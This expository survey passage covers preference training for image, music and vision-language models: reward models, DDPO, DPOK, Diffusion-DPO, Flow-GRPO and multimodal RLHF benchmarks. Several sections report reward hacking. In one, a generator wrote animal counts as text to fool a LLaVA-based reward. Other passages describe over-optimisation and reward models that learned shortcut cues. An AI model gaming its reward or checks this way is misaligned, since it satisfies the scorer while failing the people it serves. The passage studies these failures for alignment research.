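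The team built the reward model from BLIP, a model that relates images to text, and trained it with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. It overfitted quickly, so they froze 70% of its transformer layers. The reward model matched 65.1% of the annotators' choices, about the rate at which annotators agreed with each other (65.3%). Using 8,000 training prompts instead of 1,000 raised its accuracy by only about two percentage points.

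*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) gave users no criteria for judging images. Users of its web app wrote a prompt, saw two images and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one. NVIDIA's text annotators could not declare a tie, but in the *Pick-a-Pic* pilot, allowing ties made users more engaged and raised agreement between users. The app gathered 968,965 judgements from 6,394 users, and the team trained its reward model, PickScore, on 583,747 of those judgements.

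PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for ImageReward and 68.0% for human "experts", who were friends and colleagues of the team. Ties earned half a point, so random guessing scored 56.8%. The gap between PickScore and the experts is within the margin of error because the test had only 500 examples. The experts also had to guess what somebody else had wanted from a prompt. PickScore sometimes gave a higher score to a prettier image than to one that followed the prompt more closely.

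### Denoising as a series of decisions

Let $x$ be the prompt, $z_T$ the initial noise and $z_0$ the finished image. Many sequences of partly denoised images can end in the same picture, so its probability is an integral over all of them:

$$\pi_\theta(z_0 \mid x) = \int p(z_T) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(z_{t-1} \mid z_t, x) \; dz_1 \cdots dz_T$$

Nobody can compute this for a real model. But each factor inside the product is simple. At every step the network predicts a mean $\mu_\theta$, and the sampler adds a known amount of random noise:

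$$\pi_\theta(z_{t-1} \mid z_t, x) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(z_t, x, t),\; \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), which treats each denoising step as an action. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the slightly cleaner image that comes next. The reward is zero until the last step, when the reward model scores the finished image.

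PPO's probability ratio now compares two normal distributions:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(z_{t-1} \mid z_t, x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(z_{t-1} \mid z_t, x)} = \exp\left(\frac{\|z_{t-1} - \mu_{\text{old}}\|^2 - \|z_{t-1} - \mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

For a single number in the image, with $\sigma_t = 0.1$, the old policy might predict a mean of 0.50 and sample 0.60. If an update moves the mean to 0.52, the ratio is $e^{(0.0100 - 0.0064)/0.02}$, or about 1.20. The update has made the sampled value more likely, just as an update to a language model can make a token more likely.

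DDPO puts this ratio into PPO's clipped objective, with denoising steps in place of tokens. It has no value model. The advantage is the image's reward minus a running average for that prompt, divided by the running standard deviation. In each iteration, Black and colleagues sampled 256 images, with 50 denoising steps each, and made four updates. They needed a clipping range of only 0.0001, compared with the 0.2 common for text models.

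One of their rewards was an aesthetic score from a model that other researchers had trained on 176,000 human ratings. For the prompt "wolf", training on 20,000 scored images raised the average score from 5.95 to 6.63. Training on prompts naming 45 animals also improved pictures of animals that were not in those prompts.

#### Adding the KL penalty

DDPO had no KL penalty. In work done at the same time, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, added one. The divergence between two models' finished images is as hard to compute as the image's probability, but the divergences at each step add up to an upper bound on it. DPOK maximises

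$$\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\, r(x, z_0) - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(z_{t-1} \mid z_t, x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(z_{t-1} \mid z_t, x)\big)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the reward and the penalty. For two normal distributions with the same variance, each divergence is the squared distance between the means divided by $2\sigma_t^2$. In the example above, if the reference model predicts 0.50 and the policy 0.52, the divergence is $0.0004/0.02 = 0.02$.

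Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, with ImageReward as the reward. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55 on one set of 104 prompts and from 0.13 to 0.58 on another of 183, while an aesthetic score barely changed. For these larger sets they also trained a value model, which improved the final reward.

Preference training also corrected some misinterpretations of prompts. The original model often produced pictures of whiskey for "Four roses", because a whiskey brand has that name. After training on that prompt, it produced pictures of flowers, and the score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

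#### Sending the gradient through the picture

Image models can be trained on the reward more directly than models that sample text. An image is a set of continuous numbers, so training can use the gradient of the reward model's score with respect to each number and backpropagate it into the generator. Doing this through every denoising step takes a lot of memory and can be unstable.

In a method they called reward feedback learning, Xu and colleagues sent the gradient through just one step, picked at random from the last ten of 40. By then an image's score indicated its final quality, whereas in the first 15 steps every image scored badly. On real users' prompts, people preferred the method's images to the original model's 58.8% of the time. The method uses a reward model fitted to human comparisons, but no reinforcement learning.

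### Music made of tokens

Some generators do produce tokens. MusicLM, a Google model that turns a text description into music, predicts audio tokens one at a time, so its developers could reuse the language model pipeline with few changes.

In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) let the public try MusicLM. Each prompt produced two 20-second clips, and users could award a trophy to the one they liked better. The researchers gave no instructions because they wanted people's overall taste. They kept choices only from users who had listened to both clips, which left 300,000 pairs.

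The reward model matched 60% of the users' choices. When members of the team judged 156 of the pairs, they also matched 60%. People seem to agree less about music than about text or pictures, although the tests differ.

| What people compared | Reward model's match with their choices | Other people's match |
|---|---|---|
| Text (InstructGPT) | 72% | About 73% |
| Images (ImageReward) | 65% | 65% |
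| Images, with half a point for ties (PickScore) | 70.5% | 68% |
| Music (MusicRL) | 60% | 60% |

For the third step, Cideron and colleagues used REINFORCE with a KL penalty and a value model, but without PPO's clipping. They trained the first of three models on two automatic scores, one for match with the prompt and one for sound quality. They trained the second on user preferences, and the third on the automatic scores and then on user preferences. Experienced listeners compared the results on 101 prompts. Excluding ties, they preferred the first model to the original MusicLM 83% of the time, the second 74% and the third 87%.

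User preferences therefore added information that the automatic scores lacked. The combined model also won 66% of the time against the model trained only on automatic scores. But the listeners were not the users who had supplied the preferences, and they were told to consider the prompt and sound quality, which may have favoured the automatic scores.

The users apparently cared about things other than prompt match and sound quality. They preferred the clip that better matched the prompt, according to the automatic score, only 51.6% of the time, and the clip with better sound quality 53.3% of the time. Training on their preferences slightly lowered the match with the prompt. The policy began to over-optimise the preference reward in under 2,000 steps, while the other rewards took about 10,000 steps to optimise.

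Speech generators can also use diffusion. *DLPO* (2024) applied the denoising approach to a text-to-speech model and tested KL penalties inside and outside the reward.

### From DDPO to the methods of 2026

#### Diffusion-DPO

DPO also needs the probability of a whole output. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids computing it. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that Diffusion-DPO replaces the loss over the whole denoising sequence with an upper bound, then approximates the log-probabilities with ordinary denoising errors.

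Training adds noise to both images in a preference pair and asks the policy and the reference model to predict that noise. If $e$ is the squared error of a prediction, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(-\beta T \omega\, \Delta\big), \qquad \Delta = \big(e_\theta^{\text{chosen}} - e_{\text{ref}}^{\text{chosen}}\big) - \big(e_\theta^{\text{rejected}} - e_{\text{ref}}^{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

where $\omega$ is a weight that depends on the noise level. Suppose that the reference model's error is 0.20 on both images, and the policy's is 0.18 on the chosen image and 0.21 on the rejected one. Then $\Delta = -0.03$. If $\beta T \omega = 20$, the policy gives the recorded choice a probability of 65%. Training lowers the loss by making the policy relatively better at denoising images that people like. Like DPO for text, it learns only from the examples in the dataset.

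#### Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO

Many newer image and video generators use flow matching. During training, the model receives mixtures $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t z_1$ of a real image $z_0$ and noise $z_1$, and learns to predict the direction $v = z_1 - z_0$ from the image to the noise. To generate an image, it starts from noise at $t = 1$ and follows this direction in reverse to $t = 0$. Only the initial noise is random, so the steps have no useful probabilities and the policy has little to explore.

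Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, put randomness back. They add noise at each step and adjust the direction to compensate:

$$z_{t+\Delta t} = z_t + \left[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(z_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\right]\Delta t + \sigma_t \sqrt{|\Delta t|}\; \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise and $\Delta t$ is negative. In the limit of small steps, the images at each stage keep the same distribution as before, but each step is now drawn from a normal distribution, as in DDPO. GRPO can then compare a group of images for the same prompt. The team used ten steps per image in training and the usual 40 afterwards, which made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward.

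Training with verifiable rewards raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's accuracy on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, from 63% to 95%. It also raised the model's accuracy in writing requested text inside an image from 59% to 92%. For example, if a prompt asks for four giraffes and a detector finds three, the reward is 0.75. The reward for GenEval came from the test's own scoring method, so 95% may overstate the improvement. On a different benchmark, the score for placing objects correctly still rose from 0.285 to 0.545, although the score for texture fell slightly.

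The same method also works with a learned preference reward. Training against PickScore raised its average score from 21.72 to 23.31.

*DanceGRPO* (2025) applied GRPO to diffusion and flow models. According to *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025), the method covers text-to-image, text-to-video and image-to-video generation, with rewards for qualities such as aesthetics and motion. *DanceGRPO* reports gains of up to 181% over its baselines. This figure is the largest improvement across several automatic measures, so it is weak evidence of the typical gain or of how much better the videos look to people.

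#### Later variants

*Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that these methods give every denoising step the same advantage, so a step that ruined the composition gets the same credit as one that sharpened the details. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) addresses this problem. *OP-GRPO* (2026) lets a model learn from images that an older policy generated.

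*DiffusionNFT* (2025) drops step probabilities. It adds noise to finished images, as in ordinary diffusion training, and contrasts good images with bad ones. The paper reports that this method was up to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends this approach to models that predict an average direction over a longer stretch of the path, and *FestDPO* (2026) adapts DPO to generators that need only a few steps. In November 2026, *VaRL* reintroduced value estimates, which GRPO had removed, to diffusion training.

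### Pictures that please the scorer

Over-optimisation is often easy to see in an image. Black and colleagues rewarded a generator when LLaVA's description of the picture resembled the prompt. When prompts asked for a specific number of animals, the generator learned to write the number in the image instead of drawing that many animals. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles, and LLaVA accepted the label. On other prompts, such as animals washing dishes, nearly all the pictures became more like cartoons. The team suggests that such scenes are usually cartoons in the original training data, or that LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily.

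Fan and colleagues ran a small test of the KL penalty, using one prompt ("A green colored rabbit") and 50 images per model. The reward and the aesthetic score were both high with the penalty, but without it the model could produce over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes.

The Flow-GRPO experiments give stronger evidence. The table shows an automatic image quality score, which was 4.07 before training.

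| Training reward | KL penalty | Result on the rewarded task | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object counts, colours and positions | No | 95% | 2.77 |
| Object counts, colours and positions | Yes | 95% | 4.01 |
| Text inside the image | No | 93% | 3.66 |
| Text inside the image | Yes | 92% | 4.06 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 |

With the first two rewards, the KL penalty prevented most of the damage and barely reduced task performance. With PickScore, training without the penalty preserved image quality but reduced variety. The images all took on a single style, and different starting noise produced nearly identical pictures. The penalty prevented this too. An automatic quality score that rates one image at a time would not have detected the loss of variety.

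Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, contrary to what Gao and colleagues found for text. The penalised runs reached about the same reward and kept their quality, but took longer to train. The two experiments used very different models and training settings, so both findings could be right. Even with the penalty, some prompts still led to reward hacking.

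### How far preference training has spread

Published research has applied preference learning to images, video and sound as well as text. ImageReward, DDPO and DPOK all appeared in spring 2023, about a year after InstructGPT. *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 200 works into four groups, one of which is visual generation. The total also includes work on vision-language models and robots, and many of the works use verifiable rewards instead of human preferences. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes explosive growth since mid-2025 in work on images, video, speech and 3D objects. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) lists a method for generating sound and video together.

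Human comparisons and Bradley-Terry reward models needed little change for use with images and music, but PPO was usually modified or replaced. DDPO kept PPO's clipping but dropped the value model, MusicRL kept the value model but dropped the clipping, and Diffusion-DPO used neither. The evidence is also uneven across media. Image researchers can use large public datasets, including a later version of Pick-a-Pic with 851,293 pairs, whereas the MusicRL preferences remain private, according to *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025).

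## Why text-only models came first

Developers applied preference training to text-only models before they applied it to models that accept images, but the size of the gap depends on what one counts. Models that accept images were common by the end of 2023. Preference data with images was much scarcer, and PPO runs against a reward model that takes images as input were scarcer still. A developer can also add an image encoder to a chat model that has already been through RLHF. The resulting vision-language model inherits that preference training, even if nobody has compared two of its answers about an image.

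### The size and date of the gap

Researchers at OpenAI trained a language model with PPO on human preferences in 2019, and InstructGPT followed in 2022. LLaVA-RLHF, which its developers believe was the first successful use of this method on a vision-language model, came out in September 2023. It appeared about a year and a half after InstructGPT and a few months after the first preference-trained image generators, and wider adoption took longer.

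*Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says that most multimodal models stopped after supervised fine-tuning, without preference alignment. Its list of training objectives starts with the one from LLaVA-RLHF, then groups 15 methods under the ordinary DPO loss and continues with modified versions of DPO. So even among teams that used preferences, few used PPO.

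They support the statement about most models with a few examples instead of a count, and their own survey includes exceptions such as Qwen2.5-VL, which had a DPO stage. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had made almost the same statement a month earlier in *MM-RLHF*. The two papers share several authors, so they are not independent evidence.

By 2026 the statement was no longer true of the best-documented models. Seed1.5-VL, Apple's 2025 models, STEP3-VL-10B and Kimi K2.5 were all trained with learned rewards on prompts that included images. *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* (July 2026) treats preference training as one of five main families of methods and also lists MiMo-VL among recent models that combine several kinds of reward. In *MSRL*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) call preference alignment one of the central drivers of progress in multimodal models.

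But they also describe a "profound scarcity" of human-labelled preference data with images. A learned reward does not have to be trained on human comparisons, and StepFun's may not have been. In late 2026, then, what is missing seems to be mainly human preference data with images and published PPO runs that use it. The largest closed developers may have plenty of this data and may have run PPO on it without publishing the results.

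### What it costs to label images

*MM-RLHF* gives the clearest account of the work involved in building a multimodal preference dataset. Zhang and colleagues grouped 10 million examples by image similarity and selected 29,997 questions. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated responses to the image questions, and three generated responses to the video questions.

| Type of question | Number |
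|---|---|
| Images, long answer | 9,575 |
| Images, short answer | 12,063 |
| Images, multiple choice | 2,125 |
| Safety | 1,999 |
| Video | 4,235 |

More than 50 annotators worked for two months, and eight experts checked their work. The annotators scored each response for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, then ranked the responses and explained the ranking. If all the responses were poor, an annotator wrote a correct one. If all were equally good, an annotator put deliberate mistakes into one of them. This process produced more than 120,000 preference pairs.

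A long image question took over 8 minutes on average, so the 9,575 long questions imply about 1,280 hours of work, or roughly 26 hours each for 50 people. This is a serious expense for a university group but a small one for a company that trains large models. The 8 minutes covered several responses, and four responses with no ties give six pairs, or about 80 seconds per pair.

Text labels were expensive too, since OpenAI's comparisons of summaries had taken thousands of hours. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, argue that comparisons with images cost substantially more because annotators have to check the text against the picture. This is plausible, but they infer it from the nature of the task rather than from a timed comparison of similar questions with and without images. LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 comparisons cost only about $3,000, so a small project was affordable.

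Far more preference data already existed for text than for images or video. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that public preference data was mostly text, with few images and hardly any video. *MSRL* could draw on a public collection of about a million labelled text preferences, but its final training stage used just 20,000 multimodal examples.

Teams could fill part of the gap with AI labels. VLFeedback, a dataset from 2023, has 80,000 examples with rankings by GPT-4V. But Zhang and colleagues found that even GPT-4o was significantly worse than human experts at comparing responses about images.

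#### What the labels bought

Zhang and colleagues used their data for a variant of DPO instead of PPO. It gives more weight to pairs that a reward model scores far apart. If $\delta$ is the gap between the two scores, the usual coefficient $\beta_0$ becomes

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0\big(1 + w(1 - e^{-k\delta})\big)$$

where $w$ sets the largest possible increase and $k$ sets how quickly the coefficient approaches it. With $\beta_0 = 0.1$, $w = 0.5$ and $k = 0.5$, a gap of 2 raises the coefficient to about 0.13, and no gap can raise it above 0.15.

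The training made LLaVA-OneVision, an open model with 7 billion parameters, much better at conversation. Its win rate on WildVision, a test built from real users' questions about images, rose from 15.2% to 37.2%. Its average rate of unsafe behaviour in the team's safety tests fell from 40.2% to 13.9%. Its MMHal-Bench score rose from 3.22 to 4.08, but the share of responses with a hallucination stayed at 38.5%. LLaVA-RLHF had shown the same pattern using PPO, a different model and much less data.

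### Reward models that learned the wrong difference

*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier et al., 2024) tested whether the datasets of the time could support a good reward model. The Apple team trained reward models on three public datasets and tested each model on held-out pairs from all three.

The datasets differ in how their makers produced the pairs. For POVID, GPT-4V added mistakes to existing answers, and the original answer counts as preferred. For RLHF-V, people corrected mistakes in a model's answers, and the corrected answer counts as preferred. VLFeedback has natural responses from 12 models. The table gives the share of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly. All three reward models started from LLaVA 1.5 with 7 billion parameters.

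| Training data | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V | Tested on VLFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| RLHF-V | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| VLFeedback | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

Guessing would score 0.50, so the results of 0.24 and 0.12 are much worse than chance. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that the reward models learned to recognise which answer had been edited. A POVID pair might contrast a correct description of an empty beach with a version to which GPT-4V has added fishing boats, so the unedited text is better. In an RLHF-V pair, the model's own description mentions the boats and an annotator has removed them, so the unedited text is worse. A reward model that has learned to score unedited text higher will do very well on POVID and badly on RLHF-V without using the image.

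Another of the team's tests supports this explanation. When the researchers prompted LLaVA 1.6, a newer model of the same size, to judge the RLHF-V pairs, it picked the better response in 82% of them. A reward model built from LLaVA 1.6 and trained on POVID did so in only 34%. The starting model could evidently tell many of the responses apart, and training on artificial pairs taught it to rely on other cues. Training on both POVID and RLHF-V raised accuracy on RLHF-V to 68%.

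A text-only reward model could learn the same shortcut from deliberately damaged answers, but text researchers had large collections of natural responses and less need for artificial ones. The shortage of data probably did harm by pushing teams towards misleading pairs that were easy to make. ByteDance Seed later avoided inserted errors for this reason. The mistakes that annotators added to good responses in *MM-RLHF* carry a similar risk.

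Noticing what is wrong is also a particular difficulty in judging images. The reward model in *MM-RLHF* writes a critique of a response and then scores it. Zhang and colleagues found that a version trained to score directly ranked every pair for a question correctly about 50% of the time. Training the model to write critiques first, with GPT-4o's expanded versions of the annotators' explanations as examples, added 17 points. When the researchers supplied the human critiques at test time, accuracy reached about 90%. Some of those critiques may have given away the ranking, but the increase suggests that the model was much better at weighing faults than at finding them.

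### PPO against these reward models

Amirloo and colleagues then used the reward models to train LLaVA 1.6 with PPO and RLOO. Training was stable with the reward model trained on VLFeedback, but with the one trained on POVID, both methods were unstable and the policy's responses collapsed. All the runs in the table used prompts and images from POVID.

| Training | Yes-or-no questions about objects (POPE) | Hallucination score, 0 to 6 | Open-ended answers (LLaVA-Bench) | Known objects mentioned in captions |
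|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 68.1% |
| DPO | 88.1 | 3.07 | 78.1 | 73.5% |
| PPO | 87.5 | 3.09 | 80.2 | 67.2% |
| RLOO | 87.2 | 2.72 | 78.7 | 64.6% |

PPO was slightly ahead of DPO on two measures and behind on the other two. When the team checked 100 POPE answers that had been marked wrong, the answer key was wrong or debatable for about 20 of them, so small differences on POPE mean little. PPO needed an extra model and more computation to get roughly the same results, so a team with limited resources had good reason to choose DPO.

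But the comparison may be unfair to PPO. The team searched over learning rates, batch sizes, numbers of epochs and values of $\beta$ for DPO, but describes less tuning for PPO, which it ran on one GPU with batches of 32. Huang and colleagues used batches of 512 for text, and Xu and colleagues had found that PPO needs large batches. The Apple team also saw signs of over-optimisation. Policies that earned more reward did no better on the tests than policies that a stronger KL penalty had kept closer to the reference model.

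A better reward model gave a more encouraging result six months later. Zang and colleagues built it from InternLM-XComposer2.5, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on preferences about text, images and video. The new labels came from GPT-4o or automatic checks. The researchers froze the image encoder and the connector, so training changed only the language model and the layer that produces the score.

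PPO against this reward model raised the policy's WildVision score from 37.5 to 74.6 and its score on MIA-Bench, a test of instruction following, from 80.4 to 84.0. Scores for most other skills barely changed. Mathematics with images went from 63.7 to 63.4, and chart reading from 82.2 to 80.5.

AI judges, which tend to favour long answers, scored the conversation tests. To limit the effect of this bias, the team had removed training pairs in which the preferred response was much longer. Without that filter, the benchmark scores rose further, which the researchers attribute to the judges' bias. Because the experiment compares PPO with fine-tuning and not with DPO, it shows that PPO can work well on images but not that it works better than DPO.

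Zang and colleagues argue that the lack of good multimodal reward models forced researchers to rely on DPO. The two sets of experiments fit this view, since PPO was unstable with a reward model that had learned a shortcut and stable with broader ones. But the datasets also differed in size and subject, and no experiment has varied the quality of the reward model alone.

### Explanations with weaker evidence

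Researchers have proposed or implied several other causes. Most describe real effects, but evidence that they delayed preference training on images is thin.

#### Answers that ignore the image

*Same Semantics, Different Paths* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on mDPO, an earlier method, for the finding that during preference training, models may ignore the image and rely mainly on the text.

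Amirloo and colleagues used this weakness to generate data. Their method, bias-driven hallucination sampling, starts from a good answer and keeps the beginning of each sentence. The software hides about 99% of the image tokens and has the model finish each sentence. The model usually fills in something plausible, such as an object that often appears in similar scenes. If the new answer means almost the same as the original, the software tries again. The original becomes the preferred response and the new answer the rejected one.

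With 5,000 such pairs and no outside judge, DPO raised LLaVA 1.6's LLaVA-Bench score from 80.9 to 86.3 and its POPE score from 86.4 to 88.8. The hallucination score stayed about the same, at 2.71, but reached 2.99 when the model generated the rejected responses during training.

Liang and colleagues measured how much worse a model can perform when it has to use an image. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B long documents either as plain text or as pictures of the same text. It scored 55.6 with the text and 35.1 with the pictures. Larger changes to the fonts, colours and spacing in the pictures lowered its score further. They then trained the model with DPO, using its answers to the plain text as the preferred responses and its answers to the pictures as the rejected ones, which raised its score with pictures to 53.8.

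Reading a page is different from describing a photo, but a reward model built from a model that neglects the image would probably be less reliable on images than on text. This neglect therefore helps explain the disappointing early results, but not why researchers preferred DPO to PPO, because it affects both methods.

#### Later starting models

The pipeline needs a model that already gives reasonable answers. OpenAI had GPT-2 for its first language experiments in 2019, but LLaVA, which takes images as well as text, appeared only in 2023. Preference training followed in the same year. These dates suggest that the pipeline was first applied to images late mainly because few suitable models existed earlier. They don't explain why so few teams followed.

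#### Alignment inherited from the language model

Many vision-language models start from a language model that has already been through preference training. Developers might reasonably have expected the behaviour learned in that training to carry over, and so seen no need for a second round. There is no direct evidence that they reasoned this way, but there is good evidence that the expectation would have been wrong.

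In *OmniAlign-V*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared vision-language models with the language models they were built on, using text-only tests of open-ended answers. When they gave InternLM2.5-7B ordinary visual fine-tuning, its score fell from 27.6 to 4.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 27.1 to 4.9 on Arena Hard. Five published models from three families, including one with a 70-billion-parameter language model, showed similar losses on both tests.

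Zhao and colleagues then replaced the old text conversations in the fine-tuning data with better ones. This fixed the model's answers to text prompts but not its answers about images.

| Text data in fine-tuning | AlpacaEval, win rate against GPT-3.5 | Arena Hard, win rate against GPT-3.5 | WildVision (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, about 40,000 examples | 31.7% | 21.6% | 18.4 |
| Better quality, 80,000 examples | 75.2% | 55.7% | 16.8 |

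Good behaviour in text conversations evidently does not carry over to images automatically. To address this, the team used a set of about 200,000 open-ended questions and detailed answers about images, first for fine-tuning and then for DPO.

#### More tokens in every prompt

Images make prompts longer. Apple's 2025 model uses 144 tokens for one image, or 720 when it divides a large image into tiles. With a 20-token question and a 300-token answer, adding a tiled image roughly triples the number of tokens that the policy and the other models have to process.

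The extra computation for images is unlikely to have been a major obstacle. The policy generates its response one token at a time, which is slow, but it can process all the image tokens at once. Amirloo and colleagues ran PPO on a single GPU by training small adapters, and reinforcement learning for Seed1.5-VL took little compute compared with pretraining. Video is harder because every frame adds tokens.

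#### Tasks with checkable answers

Many questions about images have one right answer, such as the number of objects in a photo or an angle in a diagram, so they suit verifiable rewards. Gulhane and Indurthi could use rules to check 16,192 of the 21,192 examples (76%) in the dataset they used, and they used a learned reward only for the rest. In one version, they replaced the reward model with a small text-comparison model of 22 million parameters, which measured how similar an answer was to a reference answer.

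*A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* describes a broad move towards such rewards after DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, so this move came too late to explain the slow start, but it probably explains why better reward models did not lead to many PPO runs on human preferences. Text-only training moved in the same direction, so the trend has changed both fields more than it has widened the gap between them.

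### Teaching a reward model with text first

If preferences about images are scarce, a reward model might learn most of its judgement from text. RoVRM, a visual reward model from 2025, used text preferences as extra training data. Wang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with RoVRM's, took the idea much further in *MSRL*. They trained a judge that reasons in writing before it chooses between two responses:

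1. They fine-tuned InternVL3.5, an open vision-language model, on 40,000 text examples with written reasons from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3. They then trained it with GRPO on 400,000 text preferences, rewarding it for choosing the labelled response and for using the right format.

2. They replaced the images and videos in 20,000 multimodal examples with captions written by GPT-5 and continued training. They also fine-tuned the model to reproduce its best caption-based judgements when it received the image instead.

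3. They trained it on 20,000 examples with the original images and videos.

The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter version on VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,250 comparisons of responses about images.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Multimodal preferences only | 66.6% |
| All three stages | 75.9% |
| Without the text stage | 68.8% |
| Without the caption examples | 74.3% |
| Without the final stage on images and video | 72.6% |

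The text stage mattered most. Even without the final stage, the judge beat one trained only on multimodal preferences. It is less clear which skills carry over, because the pattern of gains differed between model sizes. The 8-billion-parameter judge gained 18.2 points on general questions and 3.7 on hallucination, while a 4-billion-parameter version gained 5.8 on general questions and 15.1 on hallucination.

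In *OmniAlign-V*, by contrast, better text data did not improve answers about images, perhaps because the text was used differently. Zhao and colleagues added text examples for a policy to imitate, whereas Wang and colleagues trained a judge on text and then adapted it to images in separate steps. The ability to judge answers may transfer more easily than the ability to produce good ones. The *MSRL* experiments measured the judge's accuracy but did not test whether a policy trained against it would improve. With text-only models, a judge's accuracy has been a poor guide to that improvement.

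### How well current reward models judge images

VL-RewardBench has three parts, and its average weights them equally. Multimodal RewardBench also covers knowledge and safety. Most of the scores below come from the comparison Wang and colleagues published in March 2026, but those for InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward come from its developers. R1-Reward is another open judge trained with reinforcement learning.

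| Evaluator | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | VL-RewardBench average | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 62.4 | 74.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.6 | 78.9 | 86.7 | 73.4 | 91.1 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward (7B) | 45.0 | 50.5 | 57.6 | 51.0 | 72.2 |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward (7B) | 84.7 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 70.0 | Not reported |
| R1-Reward (7B) | 63.8 | 85.7 | 64.8 | 71.4 | 80.0 |
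| *MSRL* (8B) | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 | 80.5 |

*MSRL* has the highest average on VL-RewardBench, but its lead over Gemini 3 Pro comes entirely from the general questions. Gemini 3 Pro is slightly better at spotting hallucinations, much better at judging reasoning, and more than 10 points ahead on Multimodal RewardBench. The general questions also raise InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward's average. Zang and colleagues explain that earlier judges often declared a tie on those questions, whereas a model that gives each response a numerical score almost always picks a winner.

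MM-RLHF-Reward's low result is surprising because the model was trained on some of the most carefully collected human labels. Zhang and colleagues report that it substantially outperforms GPT-4o on a test drawn from their own dataset. On VL-RewardBench, it scores 11 points lower than GPT-4o. Reward models for images still seem to transfer poorly from one collection of comparisons to another, as they did in Apple's 2024 experiments.

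A reward model can learn to judge images without getting worse at judging text. InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward scored 88.6 on the original text-only RewardBench, compared with 87.6 for a text-only reward model built from a language model of the same family and size. The best text-only model in that comparison scored 95.1, but it had 70 billion parameters.

More capable general models have come out since March 2026, so the best current scores are probably higher. The small open judges matter more for PPO because PPO requires scoring hundreds of thousands of responses. The strongest of these judges still get about one in four comparisons wrong on VL-RewardBench.
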